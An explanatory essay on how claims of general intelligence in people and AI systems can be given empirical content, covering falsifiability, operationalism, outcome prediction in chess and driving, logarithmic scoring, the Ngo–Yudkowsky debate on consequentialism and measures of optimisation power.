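# Giving general intelligence empirical content through the outcomes it predicts

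## What it means to give "general intelligence" empirical content

General intelligence, in the broadest sense, is the ability to do well at many different kinds of task, including kinds that a person or machine was not prepared for. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century, and AI researchers call a machine that would have it artificial general intelligence (AGI). People can observe the ability only indirectly, through answers, scores and finished jobs. Giving the concept empirical content means stating which of those observations would count against a claim that one person or machine has more general intelligence than another.

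Such claims are hard to settle. Suppose that two engineers argued in September 2026 over whether GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was more generally intelligent than Claude Fable 5.1, from its rival Anthropic. The first engineer favoured Astra, which scored 166 against Fable's 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) also reported a record 170 for Astra on mathematics alone. On software engineering alone, though, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167, and the second engineer, who writes software for a living, thought that this should count for more. Neither could name a result that would change their mind. Newer scores would not have settled the argument. In November,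 *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, but the first engineer could still have rejected the index they had relied on in September.

The public argument has the same gap. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

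### What a claim rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed judging how much a claim commits its author to by what the claim rules out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he identified a statement's empirical content with the class of its potential falsifiers, the possible observations that would show it to be false. "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" has no potential falsifiers. "It will rain tomorrow" rules out a dry day. "More than ten millimetres of rain will fall before noon tomorrow" also rules out a day with only drizzle or one when the rain comes late, so it has more content than either, whether or not it turns out true.

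The empirical content of "Astra is more generally intelligent than Fable 5.1" depends on which results would count against it. If it means that Fable does not outperform Astra in any field, the software figures have already refuted it. If it means only that Fable does not have the higher average on Epoch AI's selection of benchmarks, the September results were consistent with it, but the claim is then about that selection, and a different selection might well reverse a two-point lead. If its defender would accept no result as evidence against it, it has no empirical content. The engineers were stuck because neither had chosen among these readings.

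In psychological testing, a *construct* is a property that people cannot observe directly but infer from patterns in what they do observe. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, give anxiety and self-esteem as examples from psychology and energy as one from physics. They classify human intelligence as a psychological construct and artificial intelligence as a computational one. An *operationalisation* is a rule that ties a construct to something observable. For example, the psychologist Edward Tolman tied hunger in rats to the time since their last feeding. A *criterion* is the outcome outside the test that a score is meant to predict. If a firm gives applicants a reasoning test to predict how well they will do the job, the criterion is their later job performance.

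A *latent variable* is the counterpart of a construct inside a statistical model, a quantity that appears in the equations but not in the data. One might model a pupil's marks in French and mathematics as

$$x_1 = a_1\theta + e_1, \qquad x_2 = a_2\theta + e_2$$

where $\theta$ is the latent variable (call it scholastic ability), $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the strengths with which each mark depends on it, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ stand for everything else, such as a good French teacher or a bad night's sleep.

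*Correlation* is a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a group. A value of +1 means that the plotted points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relation. If the marks and $\theta$ are in standard units, and the two leftover terms have nothing to do with $\theta$ or with each other, then the correlation between the marks is $a_1 a_2$, so strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 produce a correlation of 0.56. An unobserved quantity can therefore produce a correlation between observed ones, but the correlation doesn't prove that the unobserved quantity exists, since other models can produce the same correlation. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of about 0.45 between people's overall intelligence and how much they typically engage in intellectual activity. The square of a correlation is the share of variation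 that the two quantities have in common, here about a fifth, so many people who could think hard don't do so habitually.

### Definition by test

The simplest way to tie intelligence to observation is to pick a test and define intelligence as what it tests. The psychologist Edwin Boring famously did this in 1923, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. He was responding to general confusion about the subject. Army psychologists had reported that the average "mental age" of Americans was about fourteen, which caused some alarm in American newspapers, and the journalist Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, had warned readers not to mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a foot rule or a pair of scales.

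People usually quote the line as an example of circularity, which is a bit unfair. Boring called the definition narrow and wanted it only as a starting point, "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He planned to extend it through correlation. If some other capacity correlated with test scores at, say, 60 percent, he was content to think of it as 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent special ability. (A modern statistician would square the correlation first and get 36 percent.) He also went well beyond his own definition when he compared intelligence to power in the physicist's sense, the amount of work done in a given time. The army had competent surgeons with low scores, and Boring inferred that they must have become competent relatively late. He offered no evidence for this, but unlike the definition alone, the claim has empirical content, because the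 surgeons' records could refute it.

Four years later the physicist Percy Bridgman stated the same idea in its strongest form. He worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he wondered what a number for "pressure" meant in that range. He concluded that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" used to measure it, a view that became known as operationalism. Strictly, then, length measured by ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are two concepts. Scientists may use one word for both only as a convenience, and only as long as the two methods agree wherever both apply.

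If a measurement defines a concept, nobody can ask how well it measures that concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Donald Gillies emphasised that this extreme view makes every method of measurement automatically valid by convention. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of interactive puzzles in which an AI system must work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar environment. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses with every model, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. A strict operationalist would have to treat these as scores on two different concepts, and could not ask which better reflects Astra's intelligence. ARC Prize itself warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, which only makes sense if intelligence means something more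 than a score on ARC-AGI-3.

That something more is other connections to the world, as the history of thermometers illustrates. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to compare kiln temperatures so high that a thermometer's mercury would boil away and its glass would melt. He noticed that clay shrinks at great heat, used the shrinkage as his scale, and later converted it to Fahrenheit, which gave 21,877 degrees for his air furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that Wedgwood's figures put the melting point of silver at four and a half times a full red heat, when chemists knew from ruined silver crucibles that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. Daniell could make this objection without a reading from a rival thermometer because temperature already had connections to fuel, glow and melting that did not depend on the clay.

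A concept has more content when there are more independent ways to measure it. One test yields one quantity, with no other measurement to check it against. Two independent measurements yield one relation that could fail, and ten yield forty-five pairwise relations. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his famous sentence went too far when people took it out of context.

### Behaviour and outcome

A second way is to list what an intelligent being does. In the 1990s, fifty-two professors signed a statement defining intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, comprehend complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience. Gignac and Szodorai object that this is a list of examples without a concept that unites them. For instance, it gives no way to decide whether an ability the signatories did not think of should count.

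Lists of specific behaviour also fail when the subject becomes more capable than the people who wrote the list. Suppose an examiner in 1900 defined a skilled navigator as one who takes sightings of the sun with a sextant and works out the ship's position from printed tables. A crew with satellite positioning does neither, so it would fail the examination, even though it would reach port more reliably than anyone who passed. Something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3, where Astra needed fewer actions than ARC Prize's median human baseline on 96% of levels. An examiner who had defined skill as exploring a puzzle step by step, as people do, would have had to give Astra a lower mark for solving the levels in fewer actions.

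One can instead define intelligence by the outcomes it achieves. The prediction that a crew will reach Lisbon by Friday doesn't specify how they will steer, but it is false if they haven't arrived by then. Claims about intelligence can be tested in the same way. A spectator can expect a grandmaster to beat a beginner without being able to guess a single move. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in terms of outcomes, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Gignac and Szodorai use a similar definition but require the goals to be novel, because success at a practised task is evidence of achievement or expertise, which may come from training on that task. They concluded in 2024 that AI systems had shown more achievement and expertise than intelligence. Results on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar, like those above, have since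 weakened that conclusion, although they come from one family of puzzles.

Defining intelligence by outcomes requires naming the goal before the result is known, because otherwise anything can be said to succeed at whatever it happens to do. The choice of goal also matters. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits are observable, but Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that economic value moves with demand even when the system that produces it stays the same. By this measure, a rise in the price of translation would make a translation program more intelligent.

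A precise measure does not by itself give general intelligence empirical content. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). The blogger thezvi quotes him at length in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further transformative capabilities between roughly 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be. Anyone with the right text and software can check a model's log-perplexity to three decimal places, but hardly any result would contradict his forecast except a model that reaches 0.68 and does nothing remarkable.

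### Three senses of the term

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase itself, which people use for at least three different things.

One meaning of "general intelligence" is a capacity to reach goals in many domains. Beavers build dams and bees build hives by instinct, but a human can learn to build both, as well as radio telescopes. This capacity comes in degrees and does not require perfection in any domain. Musser notes that it also differs from level of performance, since pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

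General intelligence can also mean a statistical factor across a population. Boring observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a "common factor", an early version of what psychologists now call the general factor, or g. Such a factor summarises differences between members of a group, so it is a property of the group, not of any one member. A thousand copies of the same AI model would show no such factor, because their scores would differ only through random variation in their answers, even though each copy would be as capable as the original. Gignac and Szodorai use the phrase in this statistical sense when they describe AGI as a reflection of the variance that artificial systems' performances share, but Huang presumably did not mean it this way.

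The remaining sense is parity with human abilities. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was attacking this sense in December 2025 when he said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder, he argued that the term exists to designate human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to humans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect". LeCun's argument has some force against people who treat the human level as the mark of generality. It is much weaker against the capacity sense, which only requires that humans master many more domains than chimpanzees do.

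A year later LeCun was in a similar argument with Elon Musk. An Anthropic mathematician had announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and Musk took the announcement to mean that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most seventeen-year-olds learn in twenty hours of practice. Even if the proof holds up and LeCun is right about cars, these examples cover only two domains, and a claim about capacity across many domains needs evidence from many more.

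Definition by outcome suits the capacity sense best, and anyone who makes a claim in that sense, including the two engineers, needs to answer four questions. First, which results does the claim predict that the more intelligent system will reach and the other will not? Second, how will anyone measure whether it has reached them, and how hard they were to reach? Third, is one number enough, when Astra can lead in mathematics and trail in software? Fourth, can the number be used to predict anything that matters outside the tests, such as whether the second engineer's software gets written and works?

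## Predicting the result of an agent's actions without predicting the actions

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a puzzle about chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Suppose that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G, and that a weak player in the audience tries to guess each move before it is made. She can only guess the best move she can find, so in any given position she makes the same prediction for Kasparov as for Mr. G. Yet she believes that Kasparov is the better player. What does her belief amount to, if it doesn't change which moves she expects?

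He answers that the belief concerns the final position. If resignation counts as a legal move, every game ends in a win for Kasparov, a win for Mr. G or a draw. Each of these classes contains a vast number of positions, and the spectator has no idea which position she will see. But she gives "Kasparov wins" a higher probability than she would if she thought the men equal, and the better she thinks he is, the higher that probability. This is an *outcome prediction*, a forecast of the class of end results an agent will reach, but not of the steps it will take. It is vague, but it has content in Popper's sense because a vast number of final positions would count against it.

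### What the belief is worth in bits

One lost game would not refute her if she only thought a win was likely. Testing such a belief requires a probability and a way to score it against the results.

Chess already has a formula for the probability. In the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is $d$ points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts a half. Equal players get 0.5. For a gap of 200 points, $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316, and $1/1.316$ is 0.76. If we ignore draws (grandmasters draw a lot, but it keeps the arithmetic short), the stronger player wins 76% of the games.

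The *logarithmic score* of a forecast, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, and all others score below 0. The table compares three forecasters who watch a long match in which Kasparov wins 76% of the games.

| Probability given to "Kasparov wins" | Score when he wins | Score when he loses | Average per game |
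|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 76% | −0.40 | −2.06 | −0.80 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −1.09 |

The forecaster who says 76% gains about 0.2 bits a game over the one who can't tell the players apart. This small gain adds up over many games, because the probabilities of separate games multiply and so their logarithms add. After 100 games with 76 wins, the lead is about 20.5 bits, which means the first forecaster gave the actual sequence of results about one and a half million times the probability that the second did.

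The admirer who says 95% does worse than the forecaster who knows nothing, so overestimating someone's intelligence can make predictions worse, just as underestimating it can. The score uses a logarithm to penalize such overconfidence. A simpler rule would score each forecaster by the probability they gave to the actual result. Under that rule, someone who said 100% every time would average 0.76, while someone who honestly said 76% would average only 0.64, so forecasters would do better by exaggerating. Under the logarithmic score, forecasters can expect to do best by stating the probability they believe, and one who says 100% loses infinitely many bits the first time Kasparov loses.

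The spectator's belief that Kasparov is better does not improve her predictions of the moves, since she makes the same guesses for both players. The whole 0.2 bits comes from predicting the result.

### The drive to the airport

In Yudkowsky's other example, which has no opponent, a local friend drives a visitor to the airport in an unfamiliar city. At each junction the visitor can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and had to make a completely different series of turns.

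There are other ways to predict a result without predicting each step that leads to it. If someone turns over a coin every minute, starting from heads, we can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining the hundred turns. But the same shortcut also tells us what the coin will show at any minute along the way, such as minute 37. The visitor can predict the end of the journey but none of the intermediate points, and he doesn't need to know where the journey starts.

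The visitor does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a journey, and knows this particular city. Yudkowsky treats the last as a relation between the driver and the city. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true. The friend may secretly hope that the visitor will stay another night, or mean well but always leave half an hour late, or be an excellent driver who moved to the city yesterday and has no map.

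A missed flight shows that at least one of the three assumptions is false, but it takes more trips to find out which. Success is also hard to interpret, because a mediocre driver with a police escort arrives on time too. One reader of the essay asked how intelligence differs from wealth or power, which also help people reach their goals. Another answered that wealth lies outside the agent, so it changes when the surroundings change, while intelligence stays with the agent. Separating the driver's contribution from the car's requires comparing drivers in the same car. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 raise the same difficulty, because they came from the same model with two different sets of software around it.

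### Same moves, different endings

The probabilities an observer gives to an agent's individual actions don't determine the probability he gives to the result. Suppose the route to the airport has ten forks, and only one sequence of lefts and rights leads there. A visitor without a map is riding with a friend who he believes knows the way. He gives each turn 50%, but he expects to arrive. If the driver tossed a coin at every fork instead, the visitor would still give each turn 50%, but he would expect only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arriving. He can combine the same forecasts for the turns with such different forecasts for the result only because he doesn't know which sequence is right. With a map, he would forecast the two drivers' turns differently.

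Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, makes the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. Suppose you assign probabilities to Deep Blue's possible moves on every turn, even if you can only give each of 20 legal moves 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. You would assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves but expect their games to go very differently. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it probably found something you missed, and you should expect to do worse than you thought. But if RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered. So if Deep Blue is skilled, game records should also show that it did better after moves that baffled its opponents.

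When an agent is more capable than you, you become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of where they will lead. This state of mind is called *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and his editor, John Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. In chess, for example, if you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself.

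*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues by contradiction that people can't accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as a system that is by definition smarter than any person. This doesn't quite follow, because someone with a second copy of a chess program can predict its moves by running the copy, without getting any better at playing chess unaided. The paper's conclusion is also narrower than its title. Yampolskiy allows for statistical forecasts that beat chance, and agrees that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without predicting its intermediate steps.

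How much of this applies depends on the domain. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that even a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Superior intelligence gives no advantage against such an opponent. In chess it can give a large advantage, but a novice who can't foresee a chess program's moves still knows that it won't knock over the board.

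Unpredictability alone is not evidence of intelligence. *More on predicting agents*, an online essay, proposes comparing two agents by which can predict the other. If one agent acts according to a polynomial of degree $k$, and the other can fit polynomials of a higher degree, the second can in principle predict the first perfectly, while the first may not be able to predict the second. A reader of the essay objected that by this standard nothing is smarter than a true random number generator. Judging agents by the outcomes they achieve avoids this problem, because the coin-tossing driver is as hard to predict as anyone but almost never gets to the airport.

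### When talk of goals earns its place

Philosophers had discussed forecasts of this kind well before 2008. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. Someone taking the *physical stance* traces the electrical currents through the machine, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. Someone taking the *design stance* follows the program and assumes that nothing breaks down. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the machine as a rational agent with goals and information, works out the best move, and predicts that the machine will make it.

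Dennett was predicting moves, and he listed the ways this can go wrong. One is that the predictor may not be as good as the computer at finding the best move. Yudkowsky's spectator is in that position. She keeps Dennett's assumptions about goal and competence, but predicts only who will win instead of trying to work out the best move. A story in *The intentional stance* also involves predicting an outcome. A Martian and an Earthling, competing to make predictions, both see Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and learn that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss. From this alone the Earthling predicts that a large metallic vehicle with rubber tyres will come to a stop. To make the same prediction using physics, the Martian would have to follow the car through every gear change and traffic light.

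The intentional stance fits too many things. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) applied it to clams, thermostats, apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come, and even lightning, which his electrician said always wants to find the best way to ground. If we can ascribe goals to anything, we learn nothing about a thing by ascribing goals to it.

We can reasonably require the goal to shorten the total description of what happened. Suppose the friend makes 100 trips, each of which could end at any of 1,024 places in the city. Writing down one ending takes 10 bits (because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$), so writing down all of them takes 1,000. If 99 of the trips end at the airport, the visitor can write down "airport" once (10 bits), then how many trips ended elsewhere (about 7), which trip it was (another 7) and where it ended (10), for a total of about 34 bits. But if the trips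 ended at 100 different places, and the visitor explained each one by a sudden wish to go there, he would need 10 bits for every wish and save nothing.

Shortness isn't enough, because a tram also ends every trip at the same terminus. If workmen dig up the street, the tram stops, but the friend takes another road. Describing something by its goal therefore also requires that it reach the same result through different actions when the starting conditions change or an obstacle appears. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a related condition for animals. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and no others. They belong together because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it.

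### Pinballs and thermostats

One of the first readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball passes Yudkowsky's test. Nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers, everybody knows that it will end up in the hole, and gravity is hardly a genius. The point about the path is quite literally true. According to the research group AI Impacts, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks that the ball bounces off. (Five to the twelfth power is about 244 million, and a row of that many atoms is a couple of centimetres long.)

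Other readers answered that the pinball comparison fails as soon as someone rearranges the machine. If you raise the hole or put a barrier in front of it, the ball comes to rest somewhere else. The ball will not roll uphill to get further down on the other side, whereas the friend will drive away from the airport for a mile if the ring road is quicker. One reader added that you can predict that a pinball will reach the bottom from the chances of each bounce going left or right. The chances of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict that he will win, as RandomBlue shows, because you have to know that he is trying to win.

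Another reader raised a different objection, about physical processes that increase disorder. Someone who is 99.9999% sure that an outcome will fall in a class containing 99.9999% of all possible states knows nothing about the outcome. An outcome prediction deserves credit only if the target is small. Optimisation power measures how small the target is, in bits.

The thermostat is harder to dismiss than the pinball because it copes with disturbances. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. A reader with a background in control systems pointed out that if he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. He saw nothing strange in either thermostats or grandmasters, because in both cases something selects the actions for their effect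 on the result, so we can know the result without knowing the actions. In Kasparov's case, we just don't know how he does it.

He seems to be right, and Yudkowsky could accept most of his argument. Yudkowsky wrote that "intelligence" was too narrow a word for these situations, and used "optimization process" for the wider class, in which he included natural selection. The thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees only in a narrow range of conditions. With a candle under its sensor, it will leave the heating off even if the room is freezing. Its mechanism also fits into one sentence (the heating comes on below 20 degrees and goes off above), so saying that it *wants* the room to be at 20 degrees doesn't shorten the description. One correct outcome prediction is therefore poor evidence of intelligence.

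### Does the track record do all the work?

The same reader remarked that we can predict Kasparov will beat ordinary masters because his record shows that he can. This objection is more damaging than the thermostat. An Elo rating is a summary of past results, and someone who knew the two ratings but had no opinion about either player's intelligence would also say 76% and gain the same 0.2 bits per game. Calling an agent intelligent adds nothing unless it lets us predict a success that we could not predict from the agent's record.

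That requires a new domain. Suppose that both men learn an unfamiliar board game in the morning and play it against each other all afternoon. The game has no ratings, so a forecaster who relies on records alone has to give Kasparov a 50% chance of winning each game, while one who thinks that his chess reflects a more general ability might give him 60%. If 60% is right, the second forecaster gains about 0.03 bits a game on average, and it would take about 230 games for the results to favour that forecaster by a hundred to one. General claims of this kind take many results to test, at least when the general ability makes only a modest difference to each one.

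A further reason for caution is that the statistical relationship between success on one kind of test and success on others may differ between people and machines. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo observes that AI systems solved "grand challenges" such as chess while being far less general than people had expected such systems would need to be. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but, unlike him, could not learn a new board game at all.

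### When the goal is unknown

In chess, everyone knows the players want to win, but in other settings, as Yampolskiy notes, people may know a system's overall goal only in abstract terms such as "make the world better". A forecast that a very capable system will make the world better by its own standards rules out almost no outcomes.

Arbital offers a partial reply. If explorers found a huge alien machine with hard metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could tell that somebody had built it to move energy efficiently, and could infer that the builder was very intelligent, without knowing what the energy was for. Many different goals require the same intermediate results, so one can sometimes predict those results without knowing the goal. If the consequences of an agent's past actions fit a compact description, one can also guess that they were its goal and expect similar consequences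 in future.

The forecaster has to name any goal before the next results come in. Dennett also acknowledged that the reasoning is circular, since we assume beliefs to infer desires from actions, and assume desires to infer beliefs. For animals, he addressed this by relying on their evident need to survive, the regularities in their behaviour and the assumption that natural selection had designed them well.

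The person who sets an AI system's task can usually supply its goal. The claim is then that if systems are given any goal from a specified list, the more intelligent system will reach it more often. This avoids guessing at a system's underlying goals, as long as it pursues the tasks it receives. If a system fails a task because it was pursuing a different goal, the result tests the assumption about its goal rather than its competence.

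### Ngo and Yudkowsky on advance predictions

By 2021 Yudkowsky was resting a much larger claim on related ideas. He expected that an AI system trained until it could solve lots of novel problems would come to weigh outcomes and plan towards them, and he expected this to end in catastrophe. His name for the choice of actions by their predicted results was *consequentialism*. The usual mathematical form is expected utility theory, in which an agent assigns each outcome $o$ a utility $u(o)$, a number for how much it wants that outcome, and picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

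$$EU(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

where $p(o \mid a)$ is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action. In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky spent several hours in a text chat on whether one should trust an abstraction of this sort. (Richard Ngo is the AI researcher whose remark about chess appears above.)

Ngo started from an earlier case. Around 2008 Yudkowsky had emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design, then uses the improved design to improve itself again. But developers first got powerful systems by applying far more computing power. Ngo considered this typical of applying a strong abstraction to the real world, and thought that the world's messiness pushes outcomes in a predictable direction, away from the abstraction. Yudkowsky replied that he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. Self-improvement might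 still work as he had described, but something else happened sooner. Ngo answered that such an argument has a hidden premise, that nothing else will make the abstraction much less relevant, and that the argument is false if this premise is. Yudkowsky wrote "Sure", and added that he had learned to state such premises explicitly.

Ngo then asked several times for successful predictions that people had made with expected utility theory. Yudkowsky's most useful example was that if somebody wants money and a new regulation blocks their way of making it, they will look for a way around the regulation. As in the example of driving to the airport with a road closed, this prediction could turn out false. But somebody who had never heard of expected utility would predict the same thing, and a theory gains zero bits over common sense if it assigns the same probabilities. Yudkowsky more or less granted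 this. He said that the theory's deep predictions tend to coincide with shallow ones that people had already made, and he thought it unfair to hold that against it. For example, evolutionary psychology specifically predicts that people will enjoy sex, but people give it no credit for this because everybody already knew.

Ngo worried that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits old data, and he thought advance predictions were about the only reliable protection against this. He did not dispute that a theory deserves some credit for fitting what is already known. Yudkowsky counted only two major examples of general optimisers to learn from, humans and natural selection. Ngo thought this made the lack of successful predictions a more serious gap, while Yudkowsky thought one had to reason from the two examples as well as one could.

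Ngo and Yudkowsky continued in the comments under the transcript. Ngo suspected that expected utility, outside the artificial settings in which it is well defined, might be only an evocative metaphor, like applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows. Yudkowsky objected that Ngo was treating a piece of mathematics like a hypothesis about gravity. Calculus isn't expected to predict the planets' motion by itself, he argued, and Ngo should instead ask how closely a given real thing resembles the abstraction. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it leaves the claim that future AI systems *will* closely resemble expected utility maximisers in need of support, and Ngo still had no advance predictions by which to judge it.

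The best attempt at one came from another commenter, John Wentworth, and concerned bacteria. He predicted that one can assign a value to each substance in a cell's metabolism, including its energy carriers, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its products. Say that one reaction turns substance A plus a unit of energy into B, and another turns B back into A. If the cell runs both, the values have to satisfy

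$$v_A + v_E \le v_B \quad\text{and}\quad v_B \le v_A$$

and together these give $v_E \le 0$, so energy would have to be worthless to the cell. A cell that values energy should therefore switch one of the two reactions off. Wentworth had not seen any data on this, which made it a real advance prediction. He allowed for exceptions where a cell burns energy for some purpose that the model leaves out, such as a quick response to change, but if biologists looked into an exception and found no such purpose, he would count that heavily against the theory. Ngo welcomed this as a very useful example.

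During the original chat, Ngo had also asked for the least impressive technology that Yudkowsky's model strongly ruled out before the end of the world. Yudkowsky eventually named an AI system finding a way to synthesise two strawberries, identical down to the cells though not the molecules, and put them on a plate. He didn't think anyone could get an AI to do this without the world ending, so he would be proved wrong if it happened and the world survived. He was much less willing to say which ordinary tasks AI systems would master, and when. He pointed out that even though the rules of Go are completely known, he had not predicted in 2014 that a machine would master it in 2016, because it is hard to tell in advance how much cognitive capacity a problem requires.

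## Measuring one system by the outcomes it achieves

Even if nobody can tell in advance how much capacity a problem requires, one can try to measure afterwards how improbable the solution was. Yudkowsky proposed a way to do this in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. You list the possible outcomes, rank them by how much the agent prefers them, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total. This gives the chance that a random draw would have done as well. Its negative base-2 logarithm is the *optimisation power* in bits:

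$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of all outcomes}}$$

Suppose a machine has ten switches, each either up or down, so there are 1,024 settings. An engineer finds the one setting at which the machine runs best. The chance of doing this at random is 1 in 1,024, so she scores 10 bits. Achieving an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance of happening at random scores about 20 bits. The score doesn't require comparing her with anyone else, so the measure would work even for a system that was the only one of its kind.

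### What counts as an outcome

Now suppose that an electrician adds an eleventh switch, which cuts the power when it is up. This creates 1,024 new settings, all of them useless. The engineer leaves the new switch down, as anyone would, and sets the other ten exactly as before. But her setting is now the best of 2,048, so she scores 11 bits. With twenty such switches instead of one she would score 30, mostly for not turning the machine off. (A switch connected to nothing would add no bits, because it would double the number of best settings along with the total.)

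*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews attempts to repair the measure. It replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which describes what an observer expects to happen if the agent does nothing. If the extra switch has a one in a thousand chance of being up by default, adding it raises the engineer's score by about 0.0014 bits instead of a whole bit.

That works only if somebody can supply the default. One reader of the review pointed out that it is easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard to get one in a desert, so the default has to make tacos less likely in the desert. But working out how likely a taco is in each place is most of the work of determining how hard it is to get one, which the measure was supposed to tell us. Another reader objected that the score depends on the observer's knowledge, because a program's success no longer surprises you if you wrote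 it and know where it will end up. The reply was that the score should measure how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present, whatever the observer believes. This seems to answer the second objection but not the first.

### Luck, distance and cost

A single result may be luck. If 1,024 people who know nothing about the machine set its ten switches by tossing coins, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them scores 10 bits. Even the average coin-tosser scores about 1.4 bits, assuming no two settings are equally good. The 2023 review therefore also scores actions, by averaging the bits over all the outcomes that an action might lead to. By this standard, tossing coins scores 1.4 bits even when it happens to produce a 10-bit result. In practice, testers rarely know the probabilities, so they have to repeat the test, but two 10-bit results in a row would happen by chance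 only about once in a million attempts.

A high score can even be evidence against skill. Suppose another machine has 100 switches, and any competent engineer would set them all correctly, scoring 100 bits. A setting that scores 10 bits is better than 99.9% of random settings, but it suggests that no competent engineer set the switches. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* made this point with similar numbers. To decide whether an optimiser was at work, we have to compare how probable the outcome is with an optimiser and without one.

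The ranking also leaves out how far apart the outcomes are. A runner who finishes second of eight scores 2 bits whether she loses by a hundredth of a second or by a lap. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) explains why this is a problem when results vary. Suppose one agent reaches the best of eight outcomes half the time and the third best the other half, while a rival reaches the second best 90% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. We can't tell from the ranking alone which does better on average. If we average the bits, the first agent scores higher, 2.2 to 1.9. But if the top four outcomes pay £100, £99, £10 and £5, and the others pay nothing, the first agent averages £55 and its rival almost £90. The essay adds that someone also has to choose when to measure the outcome. A company that spends heavily on research may look worse than an idle competitor after one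 year and much better after ten.

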